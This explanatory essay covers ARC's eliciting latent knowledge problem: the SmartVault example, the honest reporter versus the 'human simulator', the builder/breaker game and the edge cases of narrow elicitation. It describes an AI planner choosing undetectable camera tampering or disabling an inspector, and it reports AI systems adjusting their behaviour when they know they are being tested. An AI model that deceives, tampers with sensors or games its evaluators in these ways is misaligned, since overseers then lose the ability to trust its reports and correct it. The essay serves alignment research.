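# Narrow and ambitious elicitation of what an AI model knows

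## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model can have latent knowledge, meaning facts that it uses in its computation but never states in its output. The problem is how to train the model to report these facts honestly when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, published it. Paul Christiano founded ARC and has also led alignment research at OpenAI (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

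### The SmartVault

ARC explains the problem with a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The vault has many sensors and machines that, used in the right combination, can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so they leave that to an AI system.

The central part of that system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People watch some of the forecast videos and rate them. Another model learns to predict the ratings, and a search procedure then looks through many action sequences for one whose forecast would earn a high rating. The vault carries out the sequence that the search selects. People can judge the result without following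 the actions, which may be far too complicated for them.

The human raters see only a video of the room. Some action sequences end with the diamond gone while the camera still shows one. In the blogger Scott Alexander's (2022) version, from *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI might easily be able to stop the thief, but the system rewards whatever gets a good rating, and the photograph gets one. Alexander therefore warns against picturing the thief as outwitting the AI. Christiano (2021) had already gone further in *My research methodology*, arguing that a staged video can look better than any future the system could really bring about, so a thorough search would select the staging. He thought this pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain.

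ARC supports adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, but does not want to rely on them, because a system whose plans nobody can follow might defeat all of them at once. A human inspector is in effect another sensor, and in the worst case the system running the vault could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself. Developers could also refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results, but ARC worries that such systems may prove very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build one anyway.

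### Adding a reporter

ARC's proposal starts from the observation that the predictor gets the video right. Suppose a planned action sequence will replace the camera's feed with a recording, and the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen. It could hardly do so unless its computation somewhere reflected the switch, because after the switch the contents of the room no longer determine the picture. People also understand what it means for a camera to show something other than what is in front of it, and they can ask about it without settling whether an AI can "lie" or "intend" anything.

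ARC adds a second output to the same network, called the reporter, which answers human questions by using the predictor's internal computation. Alexander compares this to a chess program with two outputs that draw on the same chess skill. Training rewards one output when Black wins and the other when White wins. If an honest reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?", the owner can reject the plan without learning how the trick would have worked.

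Training the reporter requires reliable answers, however, and nobody can supply them for the complicated cases, which is why the owner wanted a reporter. People can supply them for simple cases. ARC imagines an AI at the controls that is so weak that people can tell exactly what happened from the video and the list of actions. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that everybody notices. People answer questions about these cases, and the developers train the reporter until its answers match theirs, hoping that it will also answer honestly where no one can check. ARC takes this hope seriously because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer a question.

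### Two reporters that pass the same training

The hope can fail because two very different procedures both give the right answers in the easy cases. To describe them, ARC supposes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. The two nets can have different variables. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

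An ontology is the set of concepts a person or a model uses to represent the world, and here the person's and the model's ontologies differ. In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, ARC identified the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues give much of the credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who were interested in this problem long before ELK.

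A direct translator is a reporter that makes the conversion. It finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space, checks which of the human values its position falls under, and answers accordingly. A human simulator ignores almost everything the predictor has worked out. It computes what a person would conclude from only the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

Take the question "Is the diamond in the room?" and four cases:

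| Case | What happens | What people can see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | A robber carries the diamond off | A robbery, then an empty pedestal | No | No |
| Obvious camera tampering | A robber tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand putting up the photograph, then a suspiciously still picture | No | No |
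| Undetectable tampering | The diamond goes, and a perfect fake feed replaces the real one | A diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is undetectable, and such cases cannot appear in the training data with correct labels. Examples of obvious tampering do not help distinguish the reporters, because people notice the photograph and a reporter that imitates people will therefore report it too.

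More data of the same sort would not help either. Let *v* be the video, *a* the actions and *z* the values that the predictor has computed internally. The direct translator's answer is some function *T*(*z*). The human simulator's answer is *H*(*v*, *a*), the conclusion a person would draw from *v* and *a*. Every training label comes from a person who looked at *v* and *a*, so every label equals *H*(*v*, *a*). The developers have also chosen cases so simple that people and the predictor both get them right, so *H*(*v*, *a*) = *T*(*z*) in every training case. Both reporters therefore fit the data perfectly, and the data do not favor either one.

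Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If a person mislabels even one case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake, while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly. ARC mostly sets such mistakes aside because it sees plausible ways to make them very rare and thinks the problem looks hard enough without them.

If training produces the human simulator, the owner still has the original problem, and is perhaps worse off for feeling safer. A plan that ends in undetectable tampering now earns both a good-looking video and a reassuring "yes", so the search favors it as much as before.

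The two terms are still used, for example to set up the problem in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). The idea of a model that fits its answers to its examiner also seems less strange than it did in 2021. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. This suggests that AI systems already have one ingredient of a human simulator, a usable model of the person checking the answers, but it doesn't show that a reporter would become one.

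### The builder and the breaker

ARC works on the problem through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker then describes a possible situation, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions, in which the method could produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is implausible or that the method would learn the right reporter there. If the reply holds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another method. The breaker needs only one case to win, but the reporter's answer in that case must be plainly wrong while the predictor's computation reflects the truth. For example, the breaker can defeat training on easy cases by describing a situation in which it could produce the human simulator.

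In another round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which reasons as a person would after checking all hundred weaknesses. This simulator passes the new training but still fails when the AI uses an attack that no human could have thought of, such as corrupting the computer's memory through a property of transistors that people do not understand.

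ARC hopes to find a worst-case solution this way, meaning a training method that works however the model happens to represent the world. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to invent a replacement. In *returning to arc*, Christiano (2026) still gave a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. The approach is also practical because researchers can try out many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

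How strange may the breaker's case be? According to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a forum post on the method, any counterexample is fair game in worst-case reasoning, no matter how improbable. In practice there is a limit, since the case must at least be coherent. Christiano once built a failure story around an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, and then withdrew it, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. (He found that a less extreme version, with a merely unfamiliar model of the world, caused the same trouble.)

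Critics object that no real neural network reasons with a tidy Bayes net. Christiano answers that he has seen no alignment method that works because a model is messy, so a method that fails on simple reasoning probably fails on complicated reasoning too. This presumption is reasonable but unproven. The Alignment Research Center concedes on its website that its approach may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models. A method that loses the game is not guaranteed to work, but it might still work on the networks that people actually train.

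### What the reporter is for

Outer alignment is the problem of finding an objective that would be safe for a capable AI to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguished it from inner alignment, the problem of making sure that any goals a trained model develops match the objective its developers set.

The SmartVault example shows that "produce a video that people rate highly" is not a safe objective. ARC hopes that an honest reporter could help supply a better one, including for systems far more powerful than the SmartVault. Yet Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to a narrow version of ELK, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear right answer. More ambitious versions also cover borderline cases, concepts that humans lack and value judgments.

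Clear answers to straightforward questions may not be enough to keep a powerful AI safe, because much of what people care about is not clear-cut. Such answers may also be no easier to get than answers to less clear-cut questions, since a reporter can be wrong even about whether there is a diamond in a room.

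## What narrow elicitation asks for

Narrow elicitation tries to prevent only plain mistakes, such as a reporter saying the diamond is there when it is gone. ARC's definition requires the question to be "already meaningful to the human" and its right answer to be one that "would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". ARC leaves out questions that are hard because a word's meaning is unsettled, and it does not ask the model to explain new concepts. It also accepts that some important events may be so far beyond human understanding that people have no way to ask about them.

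Narrow elicitation covers questions that have a clear answer for "someone who understood" what happened, even if the people asking cannot work it out. The people watching the SmartVault's video may have no idea whether the diamond is there, but anyone who learned that a thief had taken it and switched the feed to a recording would agree that it was gone. Some of these questions are very hard. Narrow elicitation leaves out questions that would stay open even after somebody had explained everything that happened.

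Earlier work on matching an AI's concepts to human ones often focused on edge cases. ARC considered calling its report "narrow ontology identification", but chose a name it thought would mean more to machine learning researchers.

### When an answer counts as a failure

In the game between builder and breaker, the definition limits the cases the breaker may use. The breaker has to show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew better.

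ARC asks about understanding because a model that misunderstands "in the room" is not hiding anything. It counts a model as understanding the terms if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about them, such as whether the diamond would still be in the room if a thief had left a glass copy in its place. A model that can do this has what it needs to use the words as people do, so ARC does not require proof of some inner grasp of meaning.

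For an answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question should usually be about something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation should be typical. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has committed a typical robbery. It would be much less typical for someone to replace the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. If a breaker relied on that case, people would disagree about whether it counted as robbery.

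The best evidence that a model knew its answer was false is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened. For example, the predictor may predict a diamond on the screen only because it predicts that a fake will replace the real one, while the reporter answers that the real one is still there.

A reporter can meet these conditions even if the predictor does not know the truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the agent believes to be most likely. Their example is a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time. When the linesmen wrongly call a player offside and the referee repeats the call, the referee is honest but not truthful. Narrow elicitation requires honesty in this sense. If a thief's trick fools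 the predictor too, an honest reporter will repeat the mistake, and ARC does not count that as a failure.

ARC's fuller statement of the problem makes the same allowance. It starts with a model and a loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Developers may change the model and its training, but the new version must run about as fast, do about as well at its original task, and take a similar amount of computation to train. After producing its usual outputs, it must also answer questions in ordinary language. ARC asks only that it never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer. Without the limits on speed, performance and training computation, a developer could solve the problem with a slow or weak system that nobody would choose over the original.

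ARC suggests applying the same standard to the training labels. A person compares the model's answer with an alternative, and training penalizes the model's answer only if it is unambiguously worse. Small differences in wording or emphasis then aren't penalized, so the human simulator loses one advantage, its ability to copy even the arbitrary habits of the people who write the labels. The rule is harder to apply to probabilities. If the diamond did stay in the room, a person may hesitate to call a forecast of 10 percent unambiguously worse than one of 90 percent, since unlikely things do happen. ARC thinks setting up the predictor differently would solve this, by having the reporter answer questions about one definite course of events at a time.

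### Signs that a model knows something

The main difficulty in these conditions is the word "knows", for which ARC has no formal definition. It instead offers seven signs, and treats a case that clearly shows all of them as compelling evidence against a proposed solution. The table applies the signs to a case where a thief has taken the diamond from the vault and a recording has replaced the live feed, but the reporter still answers "yes".

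| Sign of knowledge | How it appears in the vault |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the world, both here and in the relevant training cases | "Is the diamond in the room?" asks about a stone and a place |
| The answer given and the better answer are very different | The reporter answers "yes" and the better answer is "no" |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | A diamond in front of a working camera shows up on the screen |
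| The model can predict how people talk about the thing, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where people can judge correctly and training rewards it | The model predicts that people would not call a picture of a diamond a diamond, and it reports obvious thefts |
| The model's original task depends on the thing | Good forecasts of the video generally require keeping track of the diamond |
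| Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the thing, and the model does better because of it | Part of the computation changes when the diamond leaves, and this improves the forecasts |
| The same feature helps the model in this particular case | The forecast matches the recording, which differs from what a live camera would have shown with the diamond safe |

Requiring the feature to improve the model's performance rules out coincidental correlations. A large network has so many internal values that a few might happen to vary with the diamond's presence while contributing nothing to the forecast. Those values would be weak evidence that the model knew where the diamond was.

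The last row is the least precise. ARC asks whether the model does better in the real case than it would in "some kind of counterfactual" where the reporter's answer was the better one. Suppose the recording differs from a live picture only in the faint flicker of individual pixels. A predictor that gets the recording's flicker right does better than it would have done if the diamond were safe and the camera live, so the sign is present even though no person could see the difference. If the recording matched the live picture in every pixel, the predictor would do equally well in both cases, and the breaker would need a different counterfactual, which ARC does not say how to choose.

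The seven signs are not a definition of knowledge. ARC does not claim that a model must show all of them to know something. It also allows for a case that shows all seven but where the builder can still argue convincingly that the model did not really know. The final decision rests on human judgment. ARC calls this unsatisfactory but does not expect a formal definition before somebody has solved the problem.

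The Alignment Research Center (ARC) went ahead without a precise definition of knowledge because every method it had examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew. A method whose only apparent failures depended on what counts as knowledge would already be substantial progress. ARC also used this informal notion of knowledge in a prize contest for algorithms for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including honorable mentions.

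Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of belief that ARC could have used. Friedl and colleagues note that representationalist theories place belief in a mind's internal representations, while dispositionalist theories define it by how a believer behaves. ARC's list draws on both, since it covers a feature inside the computation and the model's ability to use words as people do. This mixture seems sensible for spotting clear cases, because a case that satisfies both kinds of theory is hard to dismiss.

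A precise definition becomes possible if one makes the setting simpler. Friedl and colleagues describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and give each variable its own name. A question names a variable and asks for its value. Write *Y* for that variable, *o* for everything the agent observes, and Pr<sub>A</sub> for probabilities according to the agent's own model of the world. The answer *y* is then honest when

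Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other possible value *y*′.

The agent has to give its best guess. For the same question, we could instead ask how confident the agent is, or what value it expects on average.

Using this definition, they prove that the human simulator problem can still arise when concepts are shared and questions are clear. Suppose that training rewards answers the evaluator thinks are true, and that the evaluator is always right during training but wrong in some other situation. If the training method does not favor any one agent over others that also perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator.

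The definition achieves this precision by assuming that the people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers to exactly one of them. The SmartVault's owner and its predictor do not share variables like this. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it may be hard even to define ELK, because an agent might have nothing in its model that corresponds to the variable in the question. ARC has not resolved this problem either. It suggests informally that the predictor's model and the human's both make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so a translation should go from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the human's. But ARC cannot say in general what that translation should be, or why one should exist.

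### What has to be familiar

Narrow elicitation deals only with questions that people already understand, but those questions can be about situations that people don't understand. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote ARC's report, gave an example in the discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. A thief steals the diamond with technology that people find incomprehensible. The owner may be unable to follow any step of the theft, but "the diamond is gone" is no harder to understand than it would be after an ordinary burglary. The reporter therefore has to answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there.

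Mark Xu, another co-author, extended the demand by requiring a reporter to answer questions about diamonds however strange the world becomes. If the vault filled up with machines whose purpose nobody could guess, but the diamond were still on its pedestal, the honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" would be "yes". A reporter that failed to answer because the room looked nothing like its training cases would be of little use to the owner.

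The concept that the question uses and the outcome that it asks about must be familiar, but how the outcome came about, and everything around it, can be arbitrarily strange. This makes the narrow problem much broader than its name suggests. A method that gave honest answers only about ordinary burglaries would not solve it, because a powerful AI is likely to produce outcomes that people care about in ways they have never thought of.

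If the owner then asks how the diamond disappeared, ARC would accept the answer "chance", meaning everything that people do not model and treat as noise. It would also accept the answer that something beyond human understanding caused the disappearance, which might be better if people's view of the world allows for such a thing. ARC thinks the choice between the two matters little. But the reporter may use these answers only to explain the theft. It may not say that the diamond is still there, or that nothing unusual happened to it.

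Christiano gave the example of a strong Go program, which may evaluate positions with concepts that no human player has. Narrow elicitation does not require the program to teach anyone those concepts. A beginner who knows the rules can still ask whether White will win and understand the program's honest forecast, because the rules define winning. The beginner will not learn why White is ahead, which is a loss for a student of the game, but someone who only needs to know the result can do without the explanation.

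Because narrow elicitation leaves out the explanation, an owner who rejects a plan may not know how to repair it. But the search can produce another plan, and the reporter can answer the same question about that one.

### Misleading evidence and unsettled questions

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar separated two problems that can keep people from answering a question correctly. The evidence may mislead them, as a fake feed does, or the state of the world may not settle the question, in which case more evidence would not help. For example, if a person is standing exactly on the threshold of the vault, better cameras would show the position of both feet to the millimeter but still not settle whether the person is "in the room".

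Narrow elicitation deals with misleading evidence and sets unsettled questions aside. Cotra's theft is an example of misleading evidence. The diamond ends up outside the vault, however bizarre the technology, and people go wrong only because they cannot see it leave. Strangeness is likewise no excuse under Xu's demand, since a diamond can still be in a definite place in a strange world. Neither reply eliminates Kumar's unsettled states, which he worried AIs might steer towards.

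Christiano replied that individual properties are clear or unclear, not whole states of the world. In the vault full of nameless machines, nobody may be able to say whether the machines are alive, whether they are one machine or many, or whether the place is still a vault, but it can still be clear that the diamond is on its pedestal. Even an ordinary living room has many properties that nobody could settle, such as the exact point at which the pile of newspapers became a mess.

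This affects how a developer would collect training data. If clarity is judged property by property, people can keep a case that contains something confusing and drop only the confusing questions. Judging whole states would force them to discard every such case, and the reporter would never be trained on the sort of world where the owner most needs it. ARC's sketch of the training procedure takes the first approach, with a person looking at a case and then asking a question they think has an unambiguous answer there.

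Kumar's distinction is still needed, because the same question can be clear in one state and unclear in another. "Is the diamond in the room?" is easy to answer while the diamond is on the pedestal, but not if a machine has ground it to dust and spread half of the dust down the corridor. Whether a case falls under narrow elicitation therefore depends on both the question and the state, so no list of approved questions could settle this in advance.

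### Facts that people cannot detect

Kumar also objected to the basis of the definition, arguing that doubt about a fact is the same thing as doubt about detecting it. This argument has some merit, because people learn the word "diamond" from stones that they can see, weigh and scratch things with. If nothing they could ever observe would distinguish a room with a diamond from a room without one, it is not obvious that their word still marks a difference between the two.

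ARC treats undetectable tampering as a case where people cannot tell what happened although the answer is clear. On Kumar's view, if people really cannot tell, there is no clear answer. If he is right, the definition has a problem, because ARC's central example would be one of the border cases that narrow elicitation sets aside.

Christiano replied by appealing to toy universes, imaginary worlds simple enough to describe completely. In such a world, one can list all the facts, separately list what the inhabitants can observe, and see that the two lists differ.

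ARC's report describes a toy universe based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. ARC imagines people in this world who never see individual cells, only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square. They have inferred from changes in these counts that various types of objects exist, including one of size 5 that travels diagonally, which Game of Life players call a glider.

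Another pattern from the game, the boat, also has five live cells but stays where it is. While the glider remains inside one of the large squares, the count there is five at every step, as it would be for a boat. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so the people might have to wait thousands of steps before it crossed an edge and changed the count. Until then, they cannot tell which of the two patterns is there, even though the arrangement of the cells already determines the answer.

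A predictor in this world could track the cells themselves. To find the probability that a glider is at some location, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the possible histories of the grid that have the glider's cell pattern there. The human simulator works out what the counts would be and reports what people would infer from them. In this example, the direct translator is clearly the one answering the question.

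The example shows that a fact can be definite even when the people who care about it cannot detect it at the time. It does so partly by stipulation, because ARC declares that the people's word for a glider refers to a certain pattern of cells. Someone with Kumar's doubts could ask what makes the word refer to that pattern, when the people have only ever seen counts. ARC's imaginary people also have catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", for counts that confuse them, and it is much less clear which arrangements of cells those words should cover.

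For solid objects, however, Christiano's side of the argument looks stronger. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers worked out that Neptune existed, and where it was, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Galle's telescope changed what astronomers could detect, but it would be odd to say that it also made an unclear question about the planet clear. Similarly, the camera will never reveal the diamond's theft, but the diamond is in somebody's bag, and anyone who opens the bag will find it.

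ARC's signs of knowledge already partly support Kumar's point, since one of them is that the thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand. A supposed fact that could never affect anything people observe would lack that sign, and a breaker who built a case on it would struggle to persuade anyone that the reporter had failed.

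## Hard cases at the edge of clear questions

Narrow elicitation sets borderline cases aside, but a powerful AI could make them common. Suppose machines run part of a man's brain while he eats, talks and laughs on camera. Even someone who knew the position of every atom in his head might be unable to say whether he is still the same man or whether he is happy. If people could ask only questions like these, a reporter could avoid revealing the machines without ever giving a clearly wrong answer.

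ARC avoids this by asking why the scene looks the way it does. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary causal history of what people see, meaning the events they assume led to it, from every other history that would look the same to them. It doesn't have to decide whether something still "counts" as a diamond or a person.

### The ordinary story and its rivals

When people watch a forecast of happy humans, they assume that the AI met these humans' needs and kept them safe, that the humans therefore went on living normal lives, and that working sensors recorded them. ARC gives an open-ended list of six ways the pictures could stay the same while this story was false, starting with the recorded data and moving inward to the brain.

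| What happens instead | What is still as it seems | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| The data do not come from the camera | Perhaps nothing | The footage has no connection with the room |
| The camera's photodetectors fail | The data come from the camera | The data no longer depend on the light entering it |
| The camera faces a moving picture of a human | The camera works | The light comes from a picture |
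| Automata that look human move about the room | Solid, human-shaped things are there | They are not human |
| Actors play happy people | The people are real | Their smiles are a performance |
| Tiny computers control some of the original people's neurons | The original people are there | Some of their behavior comes from the computers |

The honest answer to "Is there a human in the room?" is "yes" in the last two rows, and it could be "yes" in the first two if somebody were standing in front of the broken camera. "Are these people happy?" works for the case with actors, but the answer is unclear once computers control the neurons. Only the question of why the people look happy works in every row.

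In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone has worked to make it so. A moving picture could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only if somebody tries very hard to get it right. Neurons under outside control could likewise produce a much wider range of behavior than a person normally shows, so the person seems unchanged only because the operator is imitating them. In the ordinary explanation, nobody has to make this effort, and people look much as they did an hour ago because people do not change much in an hour.

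Suppose someone has kidnapped a woman and put a double in her place. If asked why the person on camera looks like the woman who was there yesterday, the reporter must not answer that she is a normal human who has not changed much since then. As with the stolen diamond, ARC would accept "it just happened by chance", even though the kidnapper planned everything. That answer would not lead anyone to conclude that all was well.

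The test also limits the breaker, who must show that the model hid something that matters. A reporter that leaves out a detail of the kidnapping has not failed if it has made clear that the ordinary story is false.

### Bob's two answers

In one example, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". Tiny machines in his brain had changed the electrical field in a neuron, which led him to say it. ARC accepts "randomness" as an answer to why Bob said "7". On an ordinary day, the cause would be some detail of brain chemistry that people don't understand, and they would have no better explanation. ARC treats facts about the machines that people don't understand the same way.

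Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time, people can explain his answer by saying that he knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. That explanation corresponds to the usual process by which his brain recalls and reports facts, even though nobody knows in detail how the process works. Suppose someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce the word. It would then be unambiguously wrong to say that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school. By the standard for the kidnapped woman, "something you don't understand made him say it" would be an acceptable explanation.

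Both cases involve tiny machines that act on neurons, so the machines alone cannot explain why ARC treats the cases differently. People's explanation of "Paris" includes a claim about what happened inside Bob, which the machine makes false, while their explanation of "7" includes hardly any such claim. Asking "why?" therefore makes a vague question clear only where people already have an explanation that could be false.

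"Randomness" is still an explanation that can be wrong. The example assumes that the machines' influence looks random to a human observer. If Bob's choices over a week spelled out the combination to Alice's safe, "randomness" would be plainly wrong, because people understand what it means for numbers to match a combination. Influence stays hidden only if it has no pattern that people could recognize, but some harmful influences could pass as chance in this way.

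The test also depends on who is asking. A neuroscientist who could trace how people choose numbers would have an explanation that the machines might falsify, so "randomness" could be acceptable for Alice but a failure for the neuroscientist. ARC does not say this, but it follows from tying the test to what humans can already explain. The narrow problem therefore also grows as human knowledge does.

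### Chairs and ships

Physical objects raise a different difficulty, because the model may not represent the world as objects. ARC imagines an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, while the people it works for think of solid bodies that stay the same over time. At 7:06 someone asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nobody has touched the chair, the AI ought to say "yes", even if nothing in its own description of the world lasts from one minute to the next. In the person's description, the chair at 7:06 looks practically identical to the one at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

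Suppose someone secretly took the chair away at 7:05 and replaced it with a matching one. It would be unacceptable to answer that this is the same chair and looks the same because nothing has happened to it, since it looks the same because someone carefully chose the replacement. An acceptable answer would mention the swap, or at least that something other than the ordinary story explains the resemblance. This holds even if the thief used principles that no human understands.

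If the thief instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people could argue about whether it was still the "same" chair. A bare "yes" or "no" might be defensible, depending on what "same" means. But it would still be wrong to say that nothing had happened to the chair, and a reporter that gave this as its reason would fail.

In the ship of Theseus puzzle, a ship's owners replace its planks over many years until none of the original wood is left, and philosophers ask whether it is still the same ship. ARC says it does not much care, and asks instead why the ship still looks as it did. The right answer is that people who repair a ship tend to choose parts like the old ones. It would be wrong to answer that nothing has happened to the ship, or that it looks the same by chance. People understand repairs, so a reporter that attributed the likeness to chance would be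 withholding an explanation it could easily give them.

The ship is gradually replaced in the same way as the chair, but with nothing sinister behind it. The test allows replacement as long as the reporter doesn't give a false account of why the thing still looks the same. People can then decide for themselves whether they mind.

### The diamond, atom by atom

This gives a way to handle the case where someone replaces a diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms. People may never agree on whether that is robbery, but if the owner asks why the diamond looks as it did years ago, "because it has sat there undisturbed" is false. The reporter may say that someone replaced the atoms with matching ones, or that something beyond human understanding has happened to the diamond.

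Christiano examined a faster theft in ARC's 2022 follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the picture never changes. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms. Here it stays the same because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made a fake that reflects light in nearly the same way.

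But the robber might use a perfect replica, with every atom in the right position. The arrangement of atoms is then the same before and after the swap, so the explanation seems to hold again. ARC answers that the arrangement normally stays the same because the atoms sit in a deep energy well, so small disturbances cannot move them out of place. The swap was an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to leave the arrangement looking untouched, so the depth of the well does not explain why the arrangement is the same afterwards.

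ARC suggests it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason. If a robber did manage it, one could plausibly define what the robber did as "not stealing the diamond". This neatly avoids arguing about replicas, but the answer now depends on what counts as a normal reason rather than on what counts as stealing.

Charlie Steiner, replying to Christiano in 2022, described a heist in which the diamond never moves. The thief makes a copy, then forges evidence that the copy was swapped for the real diamond and that the owner covered it up. If the public believes this, the thief can sell the copy as the original. The visible evidence points to a theft, but the honest answer is that the diamond in the vault looks the same because nobody has touched it. If the copy is good enough, only their histories distinguish the two diamonds, so a reporter that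 tracked histories could clear an honest owner as well as expose a thief.

### Miasma and poison

The test gets weaker as people's own explanations get worse. ARC imagines an AI that knows viruses cause the flu, while its overseers believe in miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way the overseers can explain why so many people got sick together. They ask the AI whether miasma was present.

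The AI need not teach the overseers about germs, and ARC's intuition is that it should simply answer "yes". Something real causes such outbreaks and lets the overseers judge them confidently, and they call it "miasma". If a bioterrorist had instead found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the overseers might see the same ten patients and draw the same conclusion, but "yes" would be the wrong answer. The poisoner would have reproduced the pattern they associate with miasma without its usual cause.

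ARC says it would never accept a case like this as a compelling counterexample, because the overseers' idea of miasma is too thin on detail to support unambiguous statements. Deciding what the reporter should say would be a problem for philosophy, not machine learning. For example, if a spoiled dish made all ten guests ill, nobody planned the outbreak and no virus caused it, but it is hard to say whether believers in miasma would have been wrong to blame it. Their explanation could be false, but it is too vague for anyone to say exactly when it would be.

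### A strawberry from scratch

Asking "why?" once is not enough when someone has asked an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from nothing but raw matter. The question "Is that really a strawberry?" has no clear answer, because nobody has settled which patterns of atoms count as one, and ARC does not require the reporter to get it right.

The answers become clearer if the person asks how the strawberry got there. If the AI used methods completely alien to humans, the best explanation in human terms may be that "the atoms randomly coalesced into a strawberry" or that something beyond the person's understanding happened. Either answer would be acceptable. Saying that someone picked the strawberry from a plant would be unacceptable because that explanation, though familiar, is false.

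A person who wants a picked strawberry may still run into trouble, because "strawberry plant" is as vague as "strawberry". The AI could have made a plant from scratch with the right DNA and then picked its fruit. But an ordinary strawberry plant grew from a seed that came from another strawberry plant, and the person can ask about each ancestor in turn. Eventually they reach a plant that was alive before the AI had done anything strange, and that one was clearly a strawberry plant.

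ARC contrasts tracing an object's history with trying to learn which patterns of atoms are strawberries. A classifier of atom patterns would have to decide about every odd case an AI could build. Tracing the history back only requires each step to be of a familiar kind and the starting point to be uncontroversial.

The strawberry's origin does not settle whether it is good to eat. One made from scratch might be nice to eat, and somebody could have picked one from an ordinary garden and then poisoned it. The person still has to decide whether the origin matters, and may need to ask separately whether the strawberry was poisoned.

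### Is "the normal reason" a clear notion?

Philosophers of perception have long discussed experiences that match the scene but aren't caused by the object they seem to show. PhilPapers' *The causal theory of perception* gives the example of someone who seems to see a red ball at a spot where there is in fact a red ball. But a mirror stands in front of that ball, and the person is looking at the reflection of a duplicate. On the causal theory, the person does not see the ball behind the mirror, because that ball isn't causing the experience. The example supports ARC's assumption that people recognize a difference between the ordinary cause of an appearance and a substitute.

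The ball behind the mirror also shows that asking about the history is a stricter test than asking about the object. If a recording of the diamond plays on the owner's screen while the real diamond sits safely on its pedestal, the correct answer to "Is the diamond there?" is "yes", but the picture no longer comes from the diamond. An owner who insisted on the ordinary history would reject a plan that had not yet led to any loss. That is probably wise, because the owner could not see a later theft.

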